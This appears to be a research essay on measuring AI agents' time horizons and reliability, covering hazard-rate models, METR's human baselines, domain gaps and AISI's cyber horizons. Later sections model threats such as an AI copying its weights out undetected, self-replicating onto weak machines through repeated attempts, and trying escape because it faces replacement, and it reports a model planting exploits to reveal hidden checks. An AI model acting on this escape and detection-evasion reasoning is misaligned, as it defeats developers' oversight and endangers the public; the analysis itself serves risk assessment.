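A defender of task length can accept all this and still argue that AI must handle long tasks before it can replace people in whole roles. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that junior software engineers often need weeks on the job before they contribute economic value. An experienced caseworker remembers last month's fraud and notices when a new rule leads to absurd results. An agent that judges each claim separately would miss both. The office might therefore hand over 90% of its claims but keep two caseworkers until agents can stay coherent for a month or more. Those two could train others, so the office could still return the decisions to people.

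On this view, the time horizon limits how far the handover can go. Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives this some support. They expect AI to outcompete people in almost every role, including investing and governing, which puts the end of the process near the one-year rung of Ngo's ladder. In the comments on his essay, Christiano wrote that the slow phase could be brief, perhaps about a year, because he expected potentially catastrophic AI only shortly before a period of explosive technological change. On that timing, too, AI would be close to doing long tasks by the time people lost control.

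But an office can redesign a role to suit AI. It can keep notes on every case and have the agent read them before each decision, so that the agent needs no memory of its own. It can also leave a person in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face it from autonomous agents. In such a team, the person can provide continuity while the AI makes most of the judgements. If the person approves whatever the AI recommends, humans no longer influence the decisions, even though the role still exists and the AI's horizon is short.

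### Evidence that would decide between share and duration

Existing data suggest that, for separate office tasks, the share AI can do is a more useful measure than the length of task it can handle. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate the answers of 41 language models to about 12,000 examples of text-based work. The workers judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. For tasks ten times as long, the success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower. On METR's curve with b at 0.6, the same increase in length would lower the rate from 60% to 17%. Length is therefore a poor guide to which of these tasks AI can take over. The study doesn't show that AI can fill a role, because the models answered each task on its own.

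Records from real organisations would be a better test. If task length sets the limit, many offices should stop handing decisions to AI agents at a similar point, leaving people in charge of exceptions and long-running cases, and resume when agents' horizons on that kind of work reach weeks or months. If it doesn't, offices that use the same model should differ widely depending on cost, law and how much managers trust the model, and some should hand over every decision while horizons are still a few hours.

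Researchers could directly test how well offices recover from losing AI by switching it off in randomly chosen offices for a week and measuring the backlog and errors. If offices using the same model find recovery harder when AI does a larger share of their work, that share is the better warning sign. The time horizon is the better warning sign if offices recover easily at any share until agents can fill whole roles.

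To test this for persuasion, participants would have a series of conversations over several months, some with an AI that remembers them and others with an AI that starts afresh each time. If the AI with memory had a larger lasting effect, that would mean coherence over months matters. If both had the same effect, the number of conversations would matter more.

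## Reliability on long tasks

To judge the threat from an agent with a 16-hour horizon, we may need to know how often it fails at a ten-minute job, or whether it could ever complete a month-long one. Both depend on the whole curve relating success rate to task length.

### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple curve. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. The chance of failing in the next stretch, given that the agent has not failed yet, is called the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is

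P = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. Ord compares h to the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours completes 50% of 16-hour tasks, 25% of 32-hour tasks and 12.5% of 48-hour tasks.

The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's part, it has a 25% chance of completing both. Ord takes this as a hint that long tasks are chains of steps in which one failure ruins the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

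Solving the formula for t gives the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate:

t = h · log₂(1/P).

For 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% success, the factor is 0.0145, or about one seventieth. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is about 5 hours and the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes.

Ord plotted this curve over METR's first results and judged, without a formal comparison, that it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others. He preferred his curve because it has one adjustable number instead of two. The best model in those results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. From the 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the difference is within the noise.

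Here are both curves for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, with the slope b of METR's curve set to 0.6 as before:

| | Constant hazard | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% horizon | 83 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 14 min |
| Chance of completing an 8-hour task | 71% | 65% |
| Chance of completing a 24-hour task | 35% | 41% |
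| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 18% | 31% |
| Chance of completing a 167-hour task | 0.07% | 12% |

The logistic and half-life curves differ by at most about six percentage points between 8 and 24 hours, where most of the informative data lie. On a task of one working month, the agent has a one-in-nine chance of success under the logistic curve and less than one in a thousand under the half-life model. The two curves fit the measurements about equally well, so someone worried about a month-long operation would draw opposite conclusions depending on which one they used.

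### Whether hazard falls or rises during a task

Ord had noticed that people did not follow his constant-hazard model. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Under the model, their success rate should have dropped to 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% instead of 0.4% because it halves the rate once per doubling of length, not once per hour and a half.)

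In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) tested AI models for the same pattern. He refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

When κ is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

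In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew his hypothesis. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable parameter always fits at least as well.

On a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the chance of completing a 40-hour task is 30%, almost the same as on METR's logistic curve, but the 99% horizon is only 50 seconds. Ord found that on the curves Hamilton fitted, the Weibull 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic one. The data do not clearly favour either curve, since each fitted better for seven models in Hamilton's comparison. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, but METR's January 2026 set has 228.

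*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) seems to show the opposite. Mittal gave nine models artificial tasks with an exact number of steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date or following a hidden chain of links. Across 10,664 runs, a constant chance of failure per step described the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concluded that the chance of failure per step rises during a run.

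That fall is weak evidence, because the average appears to include steps taken after an agent's first mistake. An agent that gets one balance wrong will usually have the wrong balance from then on. If an agent had a constant 5% chance of making its first mistake at each of 30 steps and never recovered, its share of correct steps would still fall from 76% in the first third to 27% in the last.

Mittal's chain-of-links task gives better evidence of a rising hazard, since it is the same task at several lengths. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with two or four links, 67% of the time with eight and 27% with 16. If the hazard were constant, a 67% success rate at eight links would imply 82% at four and 45% at 16. However, the success rates suggest only about 15 attempts at each length, and most of the nine models were small or old by 2026.

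### Why a horizon curve can't settle it

In November, Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the kind of evidence Hamilton and Ord used can't show how the hazard changes within a task, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours, and that the hazard is constant within every task. The agent's average success rate is then 72% on two-hour tasks, 56% on four-hour tasks and 41% on eight-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the 72% would give only 51% on four-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. The agent does better than that because, although it fails most of the long hard tasks, it still succeeds on many of the easy ones. Someone who assumed a single half-life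 would wrongly conclude that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

Zhao showed that whenever an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

Running each task more than once does help. In the example, the chance that two separate runs of a two-hour task both succeed is 25% for a hard task and 87% for an easy one, or 56% on average. This is the same as the average chance that one run of a four-hour task succeeds. Zhao proved that, for any mixture of tasks with constant hazards, requiring two successes has the same effect as doubling the task's length. If the hazard falls during each task, requiring two successes is equivalent to more than doubling the length, and if the hazard rises, it is equivalent to less than doubling it.

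METR runs each task several times, so Zhao could apply the test to its data. No model showed a falling hazard. In the 2025 task set, all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes showed a rising hazard. For GPT-5, a second success was equivalent to 0.3 doublings, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Zhao obtained these figures by comparing runs launched at different times, because runs launched together might share a fault in the testing system.

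The result was weaker in the January 2026 set. Only five of the leading models had enough runs from different times, and three of them showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models showed one. The test also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Agents might become more error-prone as they go on, or tasks that take people twice as long might be more than twice as hard for AI. Telling these apart would require running the same task repeatedly and stopping it at several points.

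The three analyses disagree largely because they measure different things. Hamilton's κ describes the average over a mixture of tasks, Mittal's share of correct steps includes steps taken after a mistake, and Zhao's test compares runs of the same task. The curve across tasks can decline even if the hazard rises within each task.

Which measure of reliability to use depends on the question. To estimate an agent's chance at some unknown task that would take a person 40 hours, we need the average over easy and hard tasks, so METR's curve or Hamilton's is a better guide than a single half-life. OpenAI's data on real research work support this. Its agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours. A constant hazard would predict about 21% for tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. To predict whether a rogue agent that has stayed hidden for a week will last another, we need the hazard within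 that one operation, which nobody has measured.

### Measured 80% horizons and the objection to 50%

Measured 80% horizons are much shorter than 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum notes on METR's results, gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 follow from Zhao's fit to METR's data, and Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
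|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours | 1 h 8 min | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | At least 4 |

The half-life model predicts a ratio of 3.1, and every AI model in the table has a higher ratio. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss found that the 80% horizon also changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a typical task or the average over easy and hard tasks.

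In May 2026, METR's estimate for Mythos Preview caused alarm online, and Gary Marcus objected to the 50% bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about large language models, considers unreliability the key problem with generative AI and argues that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it. He also denied that Mythos had "broken" the chart, because METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% success, and more at 95%.

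The usual reply is that progress looks the same at 50% and 80% success rates. Ord notes that in METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. Marcus himself grants that the 80% chart has the same general shape. We should expect this if the success curve keeps its shape as models improve, since every horizon then grows by the same factor. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew 16-fold and the 50% horizon at least 16-fold. But the two don't always grow at the same rate. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about sevenfold and the 80% horizon only about threefold.

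The reply answers a worry about the trend, but Marcus is also making a point about what present systems can do. If the trends are parallel, requiring higher reliability delays the date when agents can do tasks of a given length. Going from 50% to 99% reliability takes 6.1 doublings with a constant hazard, 7.7 on METR's curve with b at 0.6, and 10.2 on the Weibull curve with κ at 0.6. At four months per doubling, agents would be 99% reliable at the 16-hour tasks they now complete half the time in about two years, two and a half years, or nearly three and a half years, respectively. Marcus is right that no one has data at 95% or 99% reliability to choose between these estimates.

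In real work, the tasks that agents complete reliably are shorter still. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The gap between these figures and Mythos Preview's four hours has several causes besides reliability, including differences in whose working time each source counts. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved.

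### When failed attempts cost nothing

How much reliability an AI needs for a harmful plan depends on what happens when it fails. Consider an agent searching the internet for badly protected computers on which to install copies of itself. If a break-in fails, it moves on to the next machine, and the owner of the first may never notice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

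1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is only 5%, the agent has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, a 90% chance in 45 and a 99% chance in 90. The relevant measure is then its 5% horizon, which is much longer than its 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 5% horizon is 69 hours with a constant hazard and about 480 hours, or nearly three working months, on METR's curve. Neither number is reliable, because both come from the far end of the curve. But both are well above 16 hours, so a 50% horizon can understate a danger as well as overstate it.

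Repeated attempts at a task are often not independent. An agent that fails because it doesn't know a technique will probably fail again for the same reason. In METR's repeated runs on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5's average success rate across all the tasks is also 50%. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time. For five attempts by GPT-5 at one of these tasks, chosen at random, the figure is only 66%, and more attempts could not raise it above 67%.

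Attacking many different targets partly solves this problem, because a method that fails on one computer may work on another with an older program or a weaker password. But more attempts don't help if every target has the same defence and the agent can't get past it. The agent must also be able to tell when it has succeeded. That's easy when it gains access to a computer, but an agent that writes 45 plans for deceiving an official still needs a way to tell which one is good.

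### When one failure raises the alarm

Suppose an AI inside a company is trying to copy its own weights to an outside server. If the company notices one suspicious transfer, it can cut off the AI's access and search for whatever else the AI has done. The AI can't learn from the failure and try again, so it needs to succeed the first time.

If it wants to run no more than a 1% risk, its 99% horizon sets the limit. For a 16-hour agent that is between 50 seconds and 14 minutes of human work, depending on the curve. A longer plan is a bigger gamble. Suppose the theft consists of ten different jobs, each of which would take a person two hours, and that a failure at any of them gives the AI away:

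| Curve | Chance of succeeding at one job | Chance of succeeding at all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 92% | 42% |
| METR's logistic curve, b = 0.6 | 86% | 22% |
| Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | 82% | 14% |

These figures again assume independence, but here a tendency to get the same result each time helps the AI. If the ten jobs are alike and it can do one reliably, it can probably do them all. Zhao cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that found that requiring four successes in a row shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4. If all tasks had the same half-life, the factor would be four.

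METR's success rates only imperfectly measure an agent's chance of avoiding detection. An agent that gives up on a task may fail without alerting anyone, while an agent that finishes it may leave obvious traces. In one test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model putting exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden checks. An exploit like that can earn a passing score and still get the agent caught.

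An AI with a short 99% horizon may still make an attempt that will probably fail. A 14% chance of success would usually deter a human thief, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month may have little to lose by trying. If ten AI systems at different companies each made one independent attempt with a 14% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78%. A catastrophe can therefore be likely even if each attempt will probably fail, unless the first failure puts every other company on guard.

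Many plans combine steps that allow only one attempt with steps that can be retried. An AI with secret weights may get one chance to steal them, but once a copy is outside its developer's systems, it can look for computers and income by trial and error. The developer has the best chance of stopping the AI before the theft, when a single mistake is still enough to expose it.

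## Whose working time sets the length of a task

Success rates and risk thresholds both refer to tasks of a given length in hours, but that length depends on who does the work, so the worker has to be specified. One of METR's tasks is to write a program that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies and catches duplicates. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, gives its recorded length as 23 hours and 37 minutes. An engineer who maintains a bank's payment system would presumably need much less time, and someone just learning to program might never finish.

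### METR's baseliners

METR measures a task's length by timing skilled people from outside the project, whom it calls baseliners. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that most of them had attended one of the world's top 100 universities and that they averaged about five years of relevant experience. They lacked context, which is knowledge that a project's experienced staff have but that is neither in the instructions nor familiar to most outside experts. For example, a program's maintainer may guess the cause of a new bug from earlier ones.

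METR tried to choose tasks that need little context, but its researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding on a network. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain why Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from two to 30 minutes, since a task in that range can take longer just because its instructions are longer.

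METR leaves failed attempts out of its averages partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom or having the wrong speciality. The resulting bias towards short times is largest for long tasks, because people failed many of them more than half the time. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises AI horizons by 28–47%, which would turn a 16-hour horizon into one of 20 to 24 hours.

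| METR's choice | Effect on measured task length |
|---|---|
| Baseliners don't know the project | Longer than for the project's own staff |
| Baseliners are unusually skilled | Shorter than for an average engineer |
| Only successful attempts count | Shorter, especially for long tasks |
| Bonuses reward speed, and people can gain by giving up early | Shorter, because slow workers drop out |
| Base pay is hourly | Possibly longer |
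| Few people attempt each task | Wrong in either direction |

An agent's horizon moves in the same direction as the task lengths, because METR reads it off them.

The rules also differ between parts of the task set. METR employees did the tasks that take under a minute, and were timed only after they had read the general instructions. On RE-Bench, contractors could use AI tools, which may have raised the human scores that an agent has to match and so made the agent's time horizon look shorter.

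### Contractors and maintainers

METR tested the effect of context on real work from one of its own code repositories. The people who maintained the repository fixed several issues, and outside contractors then attempted some of the same ones. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
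| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

The contractor's fix for issue 8 was also worse, and the maintainers would not have accepted it without changes.

METR gave the same issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models' success rates were roughly what METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, and much lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. Issue 11, for example, required only simple comments in ten files, and the models failed it in about 30 attempts. The models knew the project's tools, which contractors often didn't, but they struggled with the larger context of a real codebase.

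A 16-hour horizon is only about three hours of an insider's work if insiders are five times as fast as contractors, and 53 minutes if they are 18 times as fast. But this assumes that the ratio stays the same on long tasks, and the table gives a reason to doubt it. The gaps between contractor and insider times vary much less than the ratios, as we would expect if each contractor spent about 80 minutes learning the code and then worked as fast as an insider. In that case, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take an insider about 14 hours and 40 minutes.

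We can't tell from four short tasks which reading is right. Larger projects presumably take longer to learn, so a fixed allowance of 80 minutes is probably too low for them. From these data we can say only that an agent with a 16-hour horizon might have a horizon of anywhere from one to 15 hours if tasks were measured by an insider's working time.

### Estimated times

For 21 tasks in TH1, METR's researchers estimated the length from sources such as informal trial runs and similar tasks. Among tasks rated at eight hours or more, the share with measured rather than estimated times fell from 43% (six of 14) in TH1 to 16% (five of 31) in TH1.1. The longer tasks in TH2 also depend on estimates.

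Anyone estimating how long a task takes has to assume who is doing it. For SWE-bench Verified, the estimators assumed a worker who already knew the code, which probably made the trend steeper. METR checked six of the estimates by having its own contractors do the tasks. Four problems rated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimated range.

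METR's calculation had treated the easy problems as 3.9 minutes long, but the contractors' geometric mean was 33 minutes, more than eight times as much. The longer problems were off by only about 10%. The error affected weak models' horizons most:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
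| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Some of this gap may come from differences between the two task sets other than their time estimates. The check also fits the idea that learning the context takes a largely fixed amount of time, since outsiders lost proportionally far more time on the easy problems than on the long ones.

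In TH1.1 the estimates are mostly for the longer tasks instead. If they are too low, the best models' horizons are too low as well, and real progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people. If a typical baseliner would take twice as long on the longest tasks as the people METR used, horizons would have grown by 8.9 doublings, rather than the 7.9 between four minutes and 16 hours, and the true doubling time would be 11% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

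### Witkin's critique of the sample

Witkin considers the way METR timed people a more serious flaw than its use of artificial tasks. He objects that METR recruited most of the people it timed through its employees' professional networks, that it had only about three successful attempts per task, and that it paid people by the hour. He concludes that METR can't generalise from this group to software engineers, let alone to humans in general.

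METR's original paper says that the human times are probably noisy because the samples are small, and perhaps also skewed. METR repeated its analysis with the fastest human time for each task and then with the slowest, and reports that its results were largely robust to such changes. Fox writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the paper's authors has defended its central findings against critics of its methods.

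Witkin is right that the recruits don't represent software engineers in general, which matters if we read a horizon as the time "humans" take. But unusually skilled people would finish tasks faster, making the tasks look shorter and AI less capable. This bias therefore doesn't support his wider complaint that the chart encourages exaggerated claims about AI.

The small number of attempts per task matters less when results are combined over many tasks. Suppose one person's time typically differs from the average by a factor of 2.3, about the spread that ErnestScribbler found. The average of three people would then typically be off by a factor of 1.6, which is a large error for a single task. Over 97 tasks, independent errors of that size would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 5%. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since including the uncertainty in human times widened the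 confidence intervals for AI horizons by only 14%. However, errors shared by all the recruits would not cancel, even with more recruits from the same network.

Witkin's account of the pay is incomplete. He reports that METR paid $50–100 an hour, plus a bonus for success worth half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task. The fastest person to succeed earned a further bonus of the full hourly rate times that average. At $75 an hour and an average of four hours, someone who succeeded in three hours and was the fastest would earn $675, or $225 an hour. Someone who succeeded in six hours would earn $600, or $100 an hour. Hourly pay rewards slowness only for a person who doesn't expect to be the fastest and has no other task to move on to. METR was more concerned that people would guess quickly or give up to try a task that suited them better.

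His critique therefore undermines the labels on the vertical axis more than it undermines the trend. Those labels are needed to compare a horizon with a threshold for danger.

### The right worker for each threat

METR's baseliners are a good reference for some steps in a threat model. An AI that takes freelance programming jobs to pay for its servers competes with freelancers, who also arrive without knowing the client's code. For other threats we have to convert the horizon to a different worker's time. Here is the conversion for one agent with a 16-hour horizon. The speeds are assumptions, and only the insider's has any measurement behind it:

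| Threat | Reference worker | Speed compared with METR's baseliners | Agent's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a well-defended company | Experienced attacker | Twice as fast | 8 hours |
| Sabotaging research inside an AI company | Insider with months of context | Five times as fast | About 3 hours |
| Helping a beginner commit a crime | Novice | A tenth as fast | 160 hours |

Companies design their defences to stop professional hackers. A security team that believes its system would hold out against such hackers for a week needs to know whether an AI can do a week of their work. METR's cybersecurity baseliners were professionals, but they had less experience than its software engineering baseliners. An expert attacker may therefore be faster than they were. If so, the agent's horizon in attacker hours would be shorter than METR's figure.

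The danger of misuse comes from how much more a person can do with an AI than alone. Building a convincing copy of a bank's website might take a web developer an afternoon and a beginner several weeks. An AI with a horizon of one afternoon, measured in the developer's working time, would save the beginner those weeks. A short horizon measured in experts' time therefore doesn't show that the risk of misuse is low. Some tasks have no length in a beginner's working time because the beginner would never finish them, and the AI's help matters most for these.

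The staff of an AI company know which experiments matter, who reviews which code and what a normal result looks like. Someone who wanted to secretly corrupt a research project would need much of this knowledge. An AI agent working there may know more than a new contractor, since the company can let it read the whole codebase and years of internal messages. But it may not be able to use what it reads. The models that METR tested on its own repository could not do so well, though all of them date from 2024.

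Naam provides newer evidence on insider work. At 80% success, the task lengths that forecasters infer from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Even if experts in the field have the tenfold advantage that Naam allows them, other causes, such as unclear instructions, would have to account for the remaining factor of three or four.

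A threshold must also specify whose working time it counts. The threshold for rogue replication is "weeks", or at least 80 hours, but it is unclear whose hours these are. If they are the hours of METR's baseliners, an agent with a 16-hour horizon is 2.3 doublings short of the threshold. If they are the hours of experts who work five times as fast, the threshold is 400 baseliner hours and the agent is 4.6 doublings short. At four months per doubling, the agent would reach the expert threshold about nine months after the baseliner one.

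### Tasks without a useful human time

Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes about a million single-digit multiplications. At two seconds each, that is 556 hours, or more than three working months. A computer does it in well under a second, so an agent that could do it would not thereby have a three-month horizon in any sense that matters for a threat. A person with a computer would need only about a minute, so the definition of the worker should include the worker's tools.

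METR deals with such cases by giving baseliners and agents the same working environment. Outside RE-Bench, it also excludes attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools. If it allowed these tools, tasks would get shorter whenever the tools improved, and an agent's horizon could shrink even though the agent hadn't changed.

Other tasks are beyond any person, however long they have. Nobody can watch 10,000 servers at once and respond to each change within a second, because the moment to act passes before a person can read the first alert. METR checked that at least one person could complete every task in its set, so the set contains no tasks like this. A rogue AI could gain an advantage by reacting faster than any security team, but the extra speed would not change its time horizon.

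## Time horizons in different domains

A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks applies to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The same agent may have a much shorter horizon on tasks that require clicking through websites. Threat models usually involve several kinds of work, so to assess one we need a horizon for each kind and a way to decide which horizon sets the limit.

### METR's comparison of domains in 2025

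In mid-2025 METR calculated horizons for benchmarks outside its own task set, using ones that already came with some human data rather than timing people again. One of these is OSWorld, a set of simple jobs in ordinary desktop programs. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives a median human time of about 112 seconds for OSWorld's tasks, and people complete about 73% of them.

Human times are estimated less directly in other domains. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, allows three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each, but the hard problems take far longer than the easy ones. Driving isn't divided into tasks with a right answer, so the nearest equivalent to a horizon is the driving time after which there is a 50% chance that a person has had to take over from the car.

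The best models of the time had a horizon of about an hour and a half on METR's software tasks. In an early version of the comparison, horizons were roughly similar for PhD-level science questions, contest mathematics, questions about videos and Tesla's self-driving, but about a hundredth as long on OSWorld, or just under a minute. The OSWorld success rate from the same period gives a similar estimate. The best systems completed a little over 40% of the tasks, and on METR's curve with b at 0.6, a 40% success rate on 112-second tasks implies a horizon of about 70 seconds.

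The gap may arise because software agents work through text commands, whereas agents in OSWorld have to find the right button on a screen. The problem doesn't seem to be that models could answer questions but not act, because METR's software tasks also require an agent to act over many steps, and models did well on those.

These values are out of date. METR found similar exponential trends across the domains, but at different levels. If time horizons in two domains grow at the same rate, the lower one trails the higher by a fixed amount of time. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months at four months per doubling. At that rate, computer use would have reached about 15 minutes by November 2026 and would reach an hour and a half in late 2027. A developer that trained its models heavily on computer use could close the gap sooner.

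Rein made a similar point when he told Filan why METR focuses on software. He said that AI developers focus on it too, and that if their training methods are general, extending them to other domains might be mostly a matter of commercialisation. He accepted the objection that measuring AI where developers try hardest can overstate what it can do elsewhere.

Growth rates can differ even within programming. Epoch AI did not find the recent acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools. Epoch AI suggests one reason may be that developers did not aim recent training at this setup. It also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so it could have missed a change.

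Success rates also vary within a single domain. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves finished models. If both kinds of task took people equally long, that gap would correspond to a 16-fold difference in time horizon on METR's curve.

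### Horizons for cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is probably the best measured of the domains that matter for catastrophic risk. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported time horizons for self-contained tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks require skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code).

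AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI limits each agent to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability.

AISI's figures look low beside METR's headline numbers because AISI reports 80% horizons and METR's headline numbers are 50% horizons. On METR's curve with b at 0.6, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, so Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would correspond to about 80 minutes. The 80% horizon is more useful for judging an attack with several steps. An attack with four steps, each as long as the agent's 80% horizon, works about 41% of the time, compared with about 6% if each step is as long as its 50% horizon. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and as models improve, their 80%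 horizons also stay within that range for longer than their 50% horizons.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that figure. By February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The horizon grows 2.8-fold a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

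Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. AISI also applied its 80% standard to METR's results and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but METR's task set also includes some cybersecurity tasks, so the two measurements aren't entirely independent.

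AISI's longest tasks, like METR's, are too short to show where some models would begin to fail. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the limit makes the horizon depend partly on how efficiently a model uses tokens. A wordy model might fail a task that it could have finished with a higher limit. A criminal group or a hostile state can pay for more tokens, so AISI's horizons understate what such attackers could get from the same model.

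They could also use an open-weight model, which no developer can monitor or withdraw. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind in cyber capability. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, that delay makes the models' horizons 2.4 to 4.4 times shorter. The gap was narrower in AISI's later tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### An attack with 32 steps

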